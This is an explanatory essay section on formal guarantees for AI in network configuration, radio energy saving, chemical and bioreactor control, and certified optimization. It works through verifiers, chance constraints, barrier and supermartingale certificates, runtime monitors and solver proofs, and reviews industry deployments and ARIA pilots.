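Guarantees could help network operators in two ways. Operators could prove that routers send traffic only where it should go, which is almost entirely a matter of logic. They could also let AI save energy by turning off radio equipment when few people need it, with a guarantee that nobody is cut off. This second guarantee depends on how many people will use their phones over the next few minutes or hours, which nobody can predict exactly.

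### How a verifier checks every packet at once

Computer networks carry data in packets. Each packet has a header that includes its source and destination addresses. A router looks up the destination in its forwarding table and sends the packet out on one of its links. Most routers also use filtering rules to discard certain packets.

Engineers can't test every possible packet. A packet's two 32-bit addresses alone allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. But a router treats large groups of packets the same way, because a typical rule applies to every address that begins with certain digits. A verifier can therefore work with sets of packets, each described by a string of 0s, 1s and wildcards, where a wildcard stands for either value. The string for addresses that begin with 10.3 has 16 fixed bits and 16 wildcards, so it covers 65,536 addresses.

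The verifier treats each router as a function that turns one set into another. If a set *A* arrives, the set that leaves on a particular link is

(A ∩ F) − D

Here *F* contains the packets that the forwarding table sends to that link, and *D* contains those that the filters discard. The verifier applies each router's function in turn along every path between the two places. If no packets are left at the end of any path, the places are isolated from each other, whatever packets anyone sends. If any are left, the verifier can give engineers an example of a packet that gets through.

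### Three routers and a control subnet

Suppose a water company has three routers in a line. Router 1 serves the office, where addresses begin with 10.1. Router 2 serves the server room, where addresses begin with 10.2. Router 3 serves the control subnet, which contains the computers that run the pumps and has addresses beginning with 10.3. Each router uses its forwarding table to send packets towards the router that serves their destination.

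The specification is that no packet sent from the office reaches the control subnet. To enforce this, Router 2 has a filter on its link to Router 3 that accepts only packets whose source address begins with 10.2. The verifier starts with every packet that an office computer could send, including packets with a false source address.

| Stage | Original rules | With a source check at Router 1 |
|---|---|---|
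| Leaving the office | Any source, any destination | Any source, any destination |
| From Router 1 to Router 2 | Any source, to 10.2 or 10.3 | Source 10.1, to 10.2 or 10.3 |
| From Router 2 to Router 3 | Source 10.2, to 10.3 | None |
| Reaching the control subnet | Source 10.2, to 10.3 | None |

The original rules fail because an office computer can send packets with a server's source address. Engineers who tested the network with ordinary packets might never notice this flaw. They can fix it by making Router 1 discard any packet from the office whose source address doesn't begin with 10.1. No packet from the office could then pass both filters, because its source address would have to begin with both 10.1 and 10.2. The routers are in a line, so there is no other path to check. The rules and the last column of the table together form the certificate.

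Suppose a contractor has run a cable from the office to a spare interface on Router 3, and nobody has added it to the model. Packets sent over this cable bypass the other two routers, and Router 3 delivers any packet with a destination in 10.3. The proof therefore no longer applies to the company's network.

If the engineers add the interface to the model, the verifier will immediately find the new route. They could also make Router 3 discard traffic from the office and servers unless it arrives over the link to Router 2. The proof would then hold no matter how many cables people plugged into Router 3, but someone could still run a cable directly to a control computer.

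The proof also covers only the packets, not what computers do with them. An intruder in the office could log in to a server and send commands to the pumps from its genuine 10.2 address.

### From a university network to cloud companies

In 2012, researchers at Stanford University introduced this way of treating packets as sets and called it header space analysis. They used it to find all the forwarding loops in the university's backbone network in less than ten minutes, and they checked in 13 seconds whether traffic could pass between two subnets.

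Header space analysis starts from the forwarding tables, which routers often build by exchanging information. Batfish, a tool presented in 2015, starts from the configuration files that engineers write and computes the tables those files will produce. This lets engineers find mistakes before they change the live network.

Large cloud companies now use verification routinely. Microsoft has checked filtering rules in its Azure cloud with a tool called SecGuru since 2013. It later began checking forwarding tables by giving each router a local contract. A contract might list the links on which the router must send packets for a certain subnet. If every router meets its contract, traffic reaches the right destination across the whole data centre. Microsoft can check the routers in parallel. Amazon lets its cloud customers check whether, for example, a database is reachable from the internet, without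 sending any packets.

Alibaba's engineers reported in 2020 that they had used a verifier called Hoyan on the company's global network for more than two years, and that it had cut the failure rate of network updates by more than half in 2019. They first had to correct its assumptions about how different manufacturers' routers behave. The companies are reporting on their own tools, but routine use in important networks is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

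*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè, 2026) argues that almost no production network has a formal model, because writing one takes rare expertise and the network keeps changing. Tools such as Batfish also depend on hand-written code to interpret each manufacturer's configuration files, and any mistake in that code can silently make the tool's answers wrong.

Hè proposes using a language model to write a model of the network and a conventional solver to reason about it. In a prototype called TypoNet, the language model proposes logical rules about how the network behaves, and a second component searches for evidence that contradicts them. The language model must then repair any rule that fails.

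Hè tried this on an emulated network of 515 devices. Producing 128 rules took three hours and cost $18.60, and the language model wrote 121 of them. The rules agreed with 97.4% of the behaviour that Hè held back for testing. Without the step that looks for contradictions, agreement fell to 41%. When Hè planted 50 wrong rules, TypoNet caught 48. It could also reuse 118 of the 128 rules unchanged on a network of 1,191 devices.

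These results support Ammann's hope that AI can help people write world models, at least when there is plenty of evidence to test them against. But the solver would apply the two wrong rules that TypoNet missed in the same way as the correct ones. An emulated network is also unlikely to include cables in the real network that everyone has forgotten about.

### When AI writes the configuration

Language models can also write configuration files. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) tested the first answers of three free chatbots by loading them into an emulated network and comparing the resulting routing tables with a reference. ChatGPT's configurations were fully effective and Gemini's nearly so, but LeChat's left some routing tables incomplete. The test covered one network layout, and engineers would still need a verifier to find out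 whether, for example, forged packets could get through.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) added an automatic checker that sent errors back to the language model, GPT-4o, for repair. Only a third of the configurations had valid syntax at first, but the checker got 87.5% of the errors corrected within five rounds. Valid syntax was not enough, though. When the system had no information about the current state of the network, people judged none of its configurations correct. With a plain-language description of that state, 76.92% were correct. (The test was probably small, since this is exactly 10 out of 13.)

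Some of the remaining configurations lacked rules to block traffic. A syntax checker would accept the water company's configuration even if Router 1's source check were missing, because every line would still be well formed. A verifier like the one in the example would reject it, but only if someone had specified that the office and the control subnet must be isolated from each other.

AI could help write that specification too. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, tested how well language models turn written requests into formal network rules. GPT-5.5 translated 99.2% of 500 requests correctly. Seven much smaller models, which an operator could run on its own computers, together achieved 93.8% with the help of simple checks and by passing 17% of requests to GPT-5.5.

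The checks make sure that every place and address in the translation appears in the request, and that the number of rules is about right. It is safe to reject a translation that fails, but 5.6% of those that passed in the tests were wrong. Suppose the water company asks for a rule that lets the office reach the servers at 10.2 and blocks it from the pumps at 10.3. A translation that swaps the two addresses would pass both checks. A verifier could then correctly prove that the network meets this specification, even though the specification lets the office control the pumps and blocks it from the servers.

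Masood and Nofal's checks worked better for contradictory requests, where none of the answers that passed were wrong, than for summaries of computer logs, where up to 30% of those that passed were wrong. Because program checks can vary this much, a buyer would need to know which errors a particular check rules out.

### Letting radio cells sleep

Mobile networks need much more modelling. In *An Evaluation of RAN Sustainability Strategies in Production Networks*, Martínez-Durive, Suáres-Varela and colleagues attribute 73% of a typical operator's energy costs to the radio access network, the antennas and other equipment that connect phones to the operator.

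A mast often has several cells, each covering an area on its own frequency band. At quiet times, an operator can switch off a 5G cell and let a 4G cell serve its users. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) also lists two less drastic measures: turning off part of an antenna, or shutting down components such as the power amplifier for very short periods.

*A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) gives a specification with two numbers. While the 5G cell is off, users of the 4G cell should get a minimum data rate *T*, and the share of switch-off decisions that break this promise must stay below a limit γ. As a chance constraint, this is

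P(data rate < T while the 5G cell is off) ≤ γ

Suppose the 4G cell can carry 100 megabits per second (Mbps), *T* is 5 Mbps and γ is 5%. The cell can then serve 20 active users. If users come and go independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With a forecast average of 12, the chance of more than 20 users is about 1.2%, which is below γ, so the 5G cell can sleep. It can still sleep at a forecast average of 14, when the chance is about 4.8%. But if the forecast is 14 and the true average is 16, the chance is about 13%, which is above γ. The independence assumption may also be wrong, because a delayed train can bring hundreds of users at once.

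The operator must also decide whether the 5% is an average over many masts, which could hide one village that gets poor service every time its 5G cell sleeps. *ONDT* (2026) used a target of 5 Mbps with a much looser limit of 15%, in an emulation based on a real operator's data. The emulated network met the target "most of the time", which is useful to engineers but far from a guarantee.

TelecomTV's *Vodafone takes the BESTT route to a green RAN* describes a trial in which an antenna used about 10 watts in low-power mode and took around 30 seconds to return to full capacity. A guarantee would therefore have to cover at least the next 30 seconds of demand, since the operator can't fully wake the cell any sooner.

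### Beams and subchannels

Dalrymple's call for proposals suggested allocating beams and subchannels, which requires faster decisions. An antenna with many elements can time the signal from each one so that the waves reinforce each other in the direction of a particular phone. The resulting beam wastes less energy than sending the signal everywhere. The operator also divides its radio band into subchannels and decides which users get which ones and how much power to use on each.

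The highest data rate that a subchannel can carry is

rate = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where *B* is its width, *S* is the strength of the signal at the phone and *N* is the strength of noise and interference. If *B* is 1 megahertz and *N* is 1 unit, a signal of 15 units can carry 4 Mbps. Two such subchannels with a signal of 3 units each can also carry 4 Mbps in total, but they need only 6 units instead of 15. Spreading a user's data over more subchannels can therefore save a lot of energy, if nobody else needs them.

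Interference makes this hard to guarantee. If another beam on the first subchannel adds 4 units of interference, *S/N* falls from 15 to 3, and the rate falls from 4 to 2 Mbps. The amount of interference depends on where the phone is and what the signals bounce off, and it can change within a fraction of a second.

Telecom operators are already trying AI without formal guarantees. According to iAfrica's *ZTE and Ethio telecom Trial AI Network Tool*, the equipment maker ZTE reports that AI beam scheduling increased 4G capacity by 11% in a trial in Ethiopia. ZTE did not disclose how many sites took part.

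### World models learned from traffic

Engineers can calculate how a router will handle a packet, but they need data to learn how people use a mobile network. *RAN-JEPA* (2026) trained a world model on about 30 million records from 264 base stations. The records cover only 84 days, so they can't show how traffic changes over a year.

The training data also lacked labels showing when cells were asleep. A model can learn from such records that traffic is low at 3 a.m., but not what would happen to users if a cell were put to sleep then. This resembles the problem with fog and collisions that Zou described for self-driving cars. The RAN-JEPA researchers dealt with it by training the model further in a controlled testbed, where they could put cells to sleep and record the results.

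### Net AI's pilot

Net AI, a company that grew out of research at the University of Edinburgh, ran ARIA's telecommunications pilot on saving energy in radio access networks. According to the university's Bayes Centre, where the company has its office, the team created synthetic network data and realistic test environments in which operators can evaluate AI decisions before applying them to live networks. ARIA asked for this kind of preparation in the first phase. The team does not appear to have published a formal guarantee or a measured energy saving from the pilot.

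Net AI biases its traffic forecasts against underestimating demand, because poor service drives customers away. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a sound over-approximation, which demand would never exceed. If a forecaster adds 20% to every prediction and demand is sometimes 30% above the original forecast, the cell will still occasionally have too little capacity.

Net AI's tools typically cut radio energy use by 10 to 35%, and by up to 60% at some quiet antennas, according to the Bayes Centre. VMware, whose software can run Net AI's product, advertised a 50% reduction in a demonstration. These claims are about Net AI's products in general, not results of the ARIA pilot.

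Savings like these depend heavily on the baseline. *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) reports a saving of 72.08% compared with a network that leaves everything on. Operators already use less energy than such a network. Eureka's *Saving energy with artificial intelligence* describes the existing method, in which base stations start saving energy when traffic falls below thresholds that engineers have set by hand. If a network uses 100 units of energy with everything on, 75 with these thresholds and 70 with AI, the AI saves 30% compared with the always-on network but less than 7% compared with the thresholds.

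The total value may also be modest for any one operator. TelecomTV reports that Vodafone Group spent €900 million on energy in the year to March 2026. If 73% of that went to radio access, cutting that portion by 30% would save about €197 million a year across all of Vodafone's countries, and a guarantee would account for only part of the saving.

### Why configuration is the stronger precedent

Network configuration is a better precedent for guaranteed-safe AI than radio engineering, because large companies already use its world models, specifications and verifiers daily. Much of the world model comes directly from the instructions that routers follow. The specification is often a yes-or-no question, and when a proof fails, engineers get a specific packet to investigate. Radio engineers, by contrast, have to estimate demand and interference and decide how many users may get poor service.

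But this success is weaker evidence for ARIA's original plan than it seems, because Dalrymple's telecommunications list did not include configuration. It included beams, the capacity of the links behind the masts and long-term expansion. Configuration is closer to verified software, which he left out.

In radio networks, the method can still enforce rules that don't depend on a forecast. *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes a design in which one carrier (a band of radio frequencies) always stays on to maintain coverage, while the others can sleep. A gatekeeper could easily enforce this by blocking any command to switch off that carrier, even if the AI's forecast were wrong. This would guarantee that the AI never switches off the last signal in an area, but not that calls would get through on a crowded network or that the equipment would never break down.

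## Manufacturing and industrial process control

Factories and chemical plants are easier to model than mobile networks. Sensors already record temperatures, pressures and flows, and engineers usually know the physics and chemistry because they used them to design the plant. The operating limits are often fixed numbers, such as the highest pressure a vessel can withstand, so part of the safety specification already exists. In his 2024 call, Dalrymple suggested chemical processes, water treatment, and the bioreactors (tanks of living cells) that produce vaccines and drugs as applications.

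Plants have several layers of protection. An ordinary controller keeps a reactor near its target temperature, a separate safety system shuts the process down if the temperature goes too high, and a relief valve opens if the pressure keeps rising. An AI system could replace the ordinary controller without any change to the other layers.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend a similar arrangement for AI in general. They think nobody can yet understand a learned component well enough to show that it will hardly ever fail, and they call guaranteed-safe AI speculative. They would instead surround the AI with simpler guards that engineers can check by conventional methods. A guard in a factory often needs only a thermometer, but guards for self-driving cars are hard to build because they may themselves need AI to recognise other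 vehicles.

### Safety integrity levels

Plant engineers already set numerical targets for safety. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level of a protective system that has to act no more than once a year depends on the chance that it fails when needed, while the level of one that works continuously depends on how often it fails dangerously.

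| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose a reactor without protection would overheat dangerously once in 10 years, and its owner will accept one such accident in 20,000 years. The protective system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. To confirm this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to trigger the system about 6,000 times without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual target for the most critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion demands,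 far beyond what testing can show.

The precedent is weaker for software. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of similar relays, but a software bug causes the same failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC 61508 therefore mostly prescribes development methods for software at each level and doesn't require a calculated failure rate. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A guaranteed-safe design would try to quantify how likely the learned controller is to fail, as engineers already do for hardware.

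### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

An invariant set is a set of states that a system cannot leave once it is inside. If *x* is the present state, *w* is a disturbance and *f* gives the next state, then a set *S* is invariant when

f(x, w) ∈ S for every x in S and every w in W

where *W* contains every disturbance that the world model allows. In the water tank example, the invariant set was every level up to 100 litres.

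Suppose a controller halves any deviation from a reactor's target temperature each minute, while outside conditions add or subtract at most 1 degree. The deviation then follows

next x = x/2 + w, with |w| ≤ 1

If the deviation starts within 2 degrees, halving it leaves at most 1 degree and the disturbance adds at most 1 more, so the deviation never exceeds 2 degrees.

If disturbances can reach 1.5 degrees, a deviation of 2 degrees can grow to 2.5, and the proof fails. A band of *r* degrees is invariant only if r/2 + 1.5 ≤ r, so the smallest invariant band is 3 degrees. Repeated disturbances of 1.5 degrees would push the deviation from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, approaching 3.

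The band also depends on how well the cooling works. If deposits build up in the pipes and 60% of the deviation remains after each minute, even disturbances of 1 degree require a band of 2.5 degrees, so the certificate for a 2-degree band no longer applies.

When temperature, pressure and concentration all affect one another, it is often easier to describe the boundary of a safe region with a function. A barrier certificate is a function *B* with three properties:

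- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every w in W

A system that starts with *B* at or below zero can therefore never become unsafe. For the reactor with disturbances of up to 1 degree, B(x) = |x| − 2 works if the reactor starts within 2 degrees of the target and larger deviations count as unsafe. *B* only has to stay at or below zero, whereas the Lyapunov function for grid frequency has to keep falling.

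### When disturbances are random

Some disturbances have no useful upper limit, but engineers know roughly how likely they are. They can then use a supermartingale certificate, a function *V* that does not rise on average. For safety, it needs four properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state
- V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1
- until the system becomes unsafe, E[V(next x) | x] ≤ V(x), where E means the average over the possible disturbances

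The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/λ, because a higher chance of *V* reaching λ would raise *V*'s average above 1.

For example, suppose a chemical reaction produces heat and its cooling valve sometimes sticks. Each minute, the temperature's deviation from its target halves with probability 2/3, when the valve works, or doubles with probability 1/3, when it sticks. On average, the next deviation equals the present one, because 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. If a batch starts 1 degree above target and becomes unsafe at 16 degrees above, the deviation can serve as *V*, and the chance of overheating is at most 1/16, or about 6%. If the valve actually sticks 40% of the time, *V* rises by 10% a minute on average and the chance of overheating is about 20%.

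A failure rate of 6% would only meet SIL 1, although the comparison is rough because the certificate covers a whole batch. Results for learned controllers are further from industrial targets. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to guide a simulated agent through nine rooms without hitting the walls, along with certificates for those networks. They could not certify a single controller for the whole route, so they divided it into stages. For one move between neighbouring rooms, they guaranteed a success probability of at least 75.1%. Three stages with that guarantee would together give only about 42%.

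They also proved a better bound for cases where *V* shrinks on average. If its expected value after each step is at most γ times its present value, and the system needs at least *N* steps to become unsafe, the chance of success is at least

1 − γᴺ/λ

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, the better formula raised the guarantee from 99% to about 99.87% in a calculation for the nine-room problem. But it helps only if training finds a valid *V* with a large enough λ.

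Developers who try to certify a finished controller may have to retrain it repeatedly, with little guidance on what to improve. To avoid this, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) develops ways to learn the controller and certificate together. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) adds a second certificate for progress. The safety certificate establishes a region that the system is unlikely to leave, and the second shows that the system does its job within that region. For a reactor, this could rule out a controller that avoids overheating by never starting a batch.

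### Monitoring a certificate

A certificate may stop applying when equipment wears out. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks for evidence of this while the system runs. A single rise in the certificate function *V* does not show that the certificate has stopped applying, because random disturbances will sometimes raise *V* even if the certificate is valid. The monitor therefore has to combine many observations without raising too many false alarms.

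The monitor does this by making imaginary bets. In the valve example, it could start with a balance of 1 and stake a tenth of the balance each minute. The balance would grow by 20% if the deviation doubled and shrink by 10% if it halved. Engineers can set an alarm to go off when the balance reaches 20. If the valve sticks a third of the time, the average balance stays at 1, so the chance of the balance ever reaching 20 and setting off a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the plant runs.

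If the valve sticks 40% of the time, the balance typically takes about 300 minutes of operation to reach 20. Each batch started before then still has about a 20% chance of overheating, so the alarm mainly protects later batches.

Giacobbe and colleagues found similar delays in simulations. When a building's heating system had an 8% heating loss, their best monitor for this case detected the problem in all 50 runs, but took a median of 3,043 observations. With a 12% loss, the median fell to 732. This monitor gave more weight to past readings from similar conditions, and another, which weighted all past readings equally, detected neither problem in any run. In a simulation of tanks, no monitor detected the smaller of two disturbances. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate still holds.

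### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can use the Simplex architecture to stop a reactor that is already overheating, which a statistical alarm is too slow to do. In this architecture, an unverified high-performance controller runs the system while a monitor checks that a verified backup could still take over safely. The gatekeeper Ammann described, which looks about two steps ahead, works in much the same way.

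Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain why checking whether the next state is safe is not enough. Physical systems have inertia, so by the time a problem is one step away it may be too late to prevent it. Let *R* be the set of safe states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor should allow a command *u* only if

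f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w in W

Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 100°C, and its temperature can rise by up to 3 degrees a minute. The backup cooling takes two minutes to work, so it must start when the reactor is at 94°C or below. If the monitor reads the temperature once a minute, it has to switch to the backup at any reading above 91°C, since another minute under the main controller could take the reactor past 94°C. A monitor that checked only whether the reactor could pass 100°C in the next minute would not switch until the reading was above 97°C. From 97°C, the reactor could reach 100°C at the next reading and 106°C before the cooling worked.

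It can be hard to verify a backup controller for a system with complicated dynamics, so Mehmood and colleagues propose a version in which the backup does not need to be verified either. At each step, the main controller outputs a command and the backup adds further commands that should keep the system safe from then on. The monitor checks this whole plan against the model. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system follows the last plan that passed. The system therefore always has a safe plan to follow, provided it starts with one.

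In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks alone were in control, but all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart when the monitor was in place.

A monitor that rejects every new plan can be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps control if three conditions hold: its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup always finds a safe plan if one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

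A chemical reactor can keep heating up after its feed stops because unreacted chemicals remain inside, so a safe plan also has to include cooling.

### Learned control in working plants

Some companies already let learned controllers run industrial equipment without a published formal guarantee. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that AI was controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The AI system discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently and chose one that would save energy within the safety limits. The data centre's own control software then checked the action again. Operators could take over at any time, and conventional rules served as a backup.

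Google reported that energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over several months. It had kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for reliability. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live tests with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, at two other sites.

In early 2022, the chemical company JSR and the automation company Yokogawa let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation process for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because existing automatic methods could not control them. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator and compared its decisions with past plant data before connecting it. The plant adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

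These are the companies' own figures, but they weaken the claim that operators will not use AI for control without a proof. In each case, operators accepted conventional safeguards instead. A proof might still let them use AI over a wider range of conditions, or in plants where a mistake would be more dangerous.

Engineers use formal verification for conventional control programs. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif, an open-source tool that checks programs for the small industrial computers that run factory equipment. Such a tool can show that a program never opens two particular valves together, but it needs a model of the plant to show what will happen in the pipes. The learned controllers with certificates in research from 2025 and 2026 appear to have run only in simulations, so Google's cooling system has no certified equivalent yet.

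### The Birmingham and AstraZeneca pilot

ARIA's manufacturing pilot is a partnership between the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca. It concerns the manufacture of biopharmaceuticals, which are medicines made by or from living cells. The pilot run by HASH dealt with their supply chains. Mirco Giacobbe, who leads the Birmingham team, also has ARIA funding for a separate project on supermartingale certificates, so the team has expertise in a suitable method of proof.

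The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists the pilot as active from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027. The pilot may be one of the few that ARIA considered extending beyond March 2026.

The partners don't appear to have published any results or said which process they chose, how they modelled it or what specification they wanted to prove. Giacobbe's work on monitoring certificates would be useful in a drug factory, but his team tested it on general control problems such as the heated building.

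### Why living cells are difficult

Dalrymple's criteria exclude domains whose main difficulty is an unsolved scientific problem, yet his list includes bioreactors that produce monoclonal antibodies (proteins designed to bind to a particular target). The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report*, from an earlier week-long project with AstraZeneca, describes a major and "mostly unsolved" challenge in understanding how a bioreactor's many settings affect the amount and quality of the drug. The project searched sensor data for settings that could predict how much of the drug the cells would make.

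Scientists have partial models of cells. *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a learned controller on a simulated stem-cell culture, using equations for the cells' metabolism. But a simulation can't show whether the equations leave out something that matters in a real culture.

Errors in the predicted cell growth rate compound. If a model predicts that cells double every 24 hours but they take 26, it will overestimate their number by about 30% after five days, and a controller that relies on it may feed them too much.

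Product quality can be harder to predict than cell growth. Cells attach sugars to antibodies in a process called glycosylation, and these sugars can change how well the drug works. A tank can be at the right temperature, acidity and oxygen level and still produce antibodies with the wrong sugars. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) studies how to keep glycosylation within limits during continuous production.

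Engineers may also have to repeat much of the modelling for each product. In an interview with BioPharm International (2025), Toni Manzano, chief scientist of the software company Aizon, said that each AI model must match a particular product and set of equipment, so a company with 50 products might need at least 100 models. Aizon sells software for managing such models, but the claim is plausible, and needing so many models would make guarantees more expensive in drug production than in a domain where one model covers many sites.

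A manufacturer also needs people who understand the specification. *When AI Writes the Master Batch Record* (2026) reports that the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic products. The company had used an unvalidated AI agent to write product specifications, operating procedures and batch records. Verifying a controller against those specifications would have proved only that it did what the AI agent had written.

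The most realistic guarantees for a bioreactor concern conditions in the tank, such as temperature. Engineers can put an upper limit on how much heat the cells produce and prove that the cooling can remove it, without knowing everything that happens inside a cell. They can't prove in the same way that the antibodies will have the right sugars. But manufacturers test each batch before releasing it, and a gatekeeper could block any batch that had not passed. If the model was wrong about quality and the test detected the fault, the company would lose the batch, but no patient would receive it.

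## What AI adds to optimization that is already certified

Grid operators, factories and delivery companies were using mathematical optimization long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. An operations researcher writes down the possible decisions, the limits on them and the quantity to minimise. A program called a solver then looks for the best decision, and can often prove that no better one exists. The equations are in effect a world model, the limits are a safety specification and the proof is a certificate, so a sceptic could argue that guaranteed-safe AI is mostly a new name for operations research.

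ARIA's plans give some support to the doubt that AI adds much to certified optimization. Ammann lists energy dispatch, fleet planning and inventory management among the possible applications, and all three are standard problems in operations research. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), a paper on proofs about circuits, describes certified optimization as already "solved" and names several proof formats and checkers. An AI system that only produced a dispatch plan and a proof that the plan was safe and cheap would add little to what solvers can do.

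### Two prices that prove a dispatch is cheapest

In the earlier dispatch example, town B needed 100 MW. It took 60 MW from A at £20 each, the most the line could carry, and generated the other 40 MW itself at £50 each, for a total of £3,200 an hour. A solver can prove that this is the cheapest dispatch by supplying two prices, £50 for each megawatt of demand at B and £30 for each megawatt of the line limit.

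If *a* and *b* are the megawatts from A and B, every permitted dispatch satisfies

a + b ≥ 100 and a ≤ 60

Multiplying the first inequality by 50 and the second by 30, then subtracting, gives

20a + 50b ≥ 100 × 50 − 60 × 30 = 3,200

The left-hand side is the hourly cost, so no permitted dispatch costs less than £3,200. The prices also measure how that cost would change with demand or line capacity. Another megawatt of demand would add £50, because the line is full, and another megawatt of line capacity would save £30 by replacing power from B with power from A.

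This method is called duality. Whenever a linear problem has a cheapest solution, some set of prices proves that no other solution costs less. Finding the prices for a large grid takes a solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Poorly chosen prices can't make a false claim pass the check. For example, prices of £45 and £25 prove that the cost is at least £3,000, which is true but £200 below the minimum cost.

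### Proofs about on-or-off decisions

Prices are often not enough to prove that a plan is the cheapest when decisions are all or nothing. Suppose a town needs 100 MW and has three power stations that run at full power or not at all. X produces 70 MW for £700 an hour, Y produces 60 MW for £600, and Z produces 50 MW for £550. Each station costs at least £10 an hour per megawatt, so the total must be at least £1,000 an hour, and no other price gives a better bound. But the cheapest schedule, which runs Y and Z, costs £1,150 an hour.

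A solver can close this gap by considering two cases. If X is on, the town still needs 30 MW, so another station has to run and the cost is at least £700 + £550 = £1,250. If X is off, the town needs both Y and Z, which cost £1,150. So no schedule costs less than £1,150.

*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced a file format for proofs of these results. Each line is an assumption (such as "X is off"), a weighted sum of earlier lines, a rounding step, or a step that combines two cases. Rounding turns "at least 3.3 stations" into "at least 4 stations". A simple program can check the file line by line without any information about how the solver found the proof.

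Without a certificate file, users have to rely on the solver's answer. Solvers can contain several hundred thousand lines of code, and they occasionally return wrong answers, partly because they round numbers during calculations. Cheung and colleagues wrote that the best most people could do was run several solvers and compare the answers. On 39 of their easier test problems, average solving time rose from 23 to 48 seconds when the solver also wrote a certificate, partly because it had to use different methods. Checking the certificate took about 12 seconds.

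Certificates have since become more practical. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), writing and checking a certificate with SCIP, a widely used solver, at most doubles the total time, and a formally verified checker is available. Certificates for hard problems can still be enormous. Those for one mathematical conjecture in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) took up 14 GB, and an earlier method would have needed more than 1 TB.

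Checkers can be wrong too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that lrat-trim, a checker for logic proofs, accepted a proof that a formula had no solution, even though setting its only variable to "false" solved it.

An optimality proof is usually not a safety proof. The operator can check that a dispatch respects the line limit by comparing the line's flow with the limit, while the prices prove only that the operator isn't overpaying. The two kinds of proof coincide when the problem is to find the worst case. In the earlier example of a learned dispatch rule, a solver's proof that 1 MW is the largest overload the neural network can cause is also a safety guarantee.

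Certified optimization already does much of what ARIA wanted a gatekeeper to do in these domains. AI could still help people write the models, solve them faster, find better algorithms or prove things that ordinary solvers can't.

### Writing the model

Optimization takes expertise. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 81% of the users of Gurobi, a commercial solver, had advanced degrees. If AI could turn documents and interviews into reliable optimization models, many more organisations could use solvers.

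Researchers usually test how well a language model formulates optimization problems by giving it a problem in words, solving the equations it writes and comparing the result with a reference answer. After removing faulty problems, Xiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o with a simple prompt got 61.2% right on NL4Opt, a set of fairly simple problems, and 38.1% on IndustryOR, a set from industry. A much smaller model trained for the task got 73.8% and 42.9%. The comparison included only AI methods, so it doesn't show how an expert would have done.

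*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists higher scores, 97.3% and 57%, on the same two sets. These are hard to interpret because Xiao and colleagues' experts had found errors in at least 26% of the original NL4Opt problems and 54% of the IndustryOR ones. On RetailOpt-190, whose answers people had verified by hand, the best score was only 31.1%, though newer models may do better.

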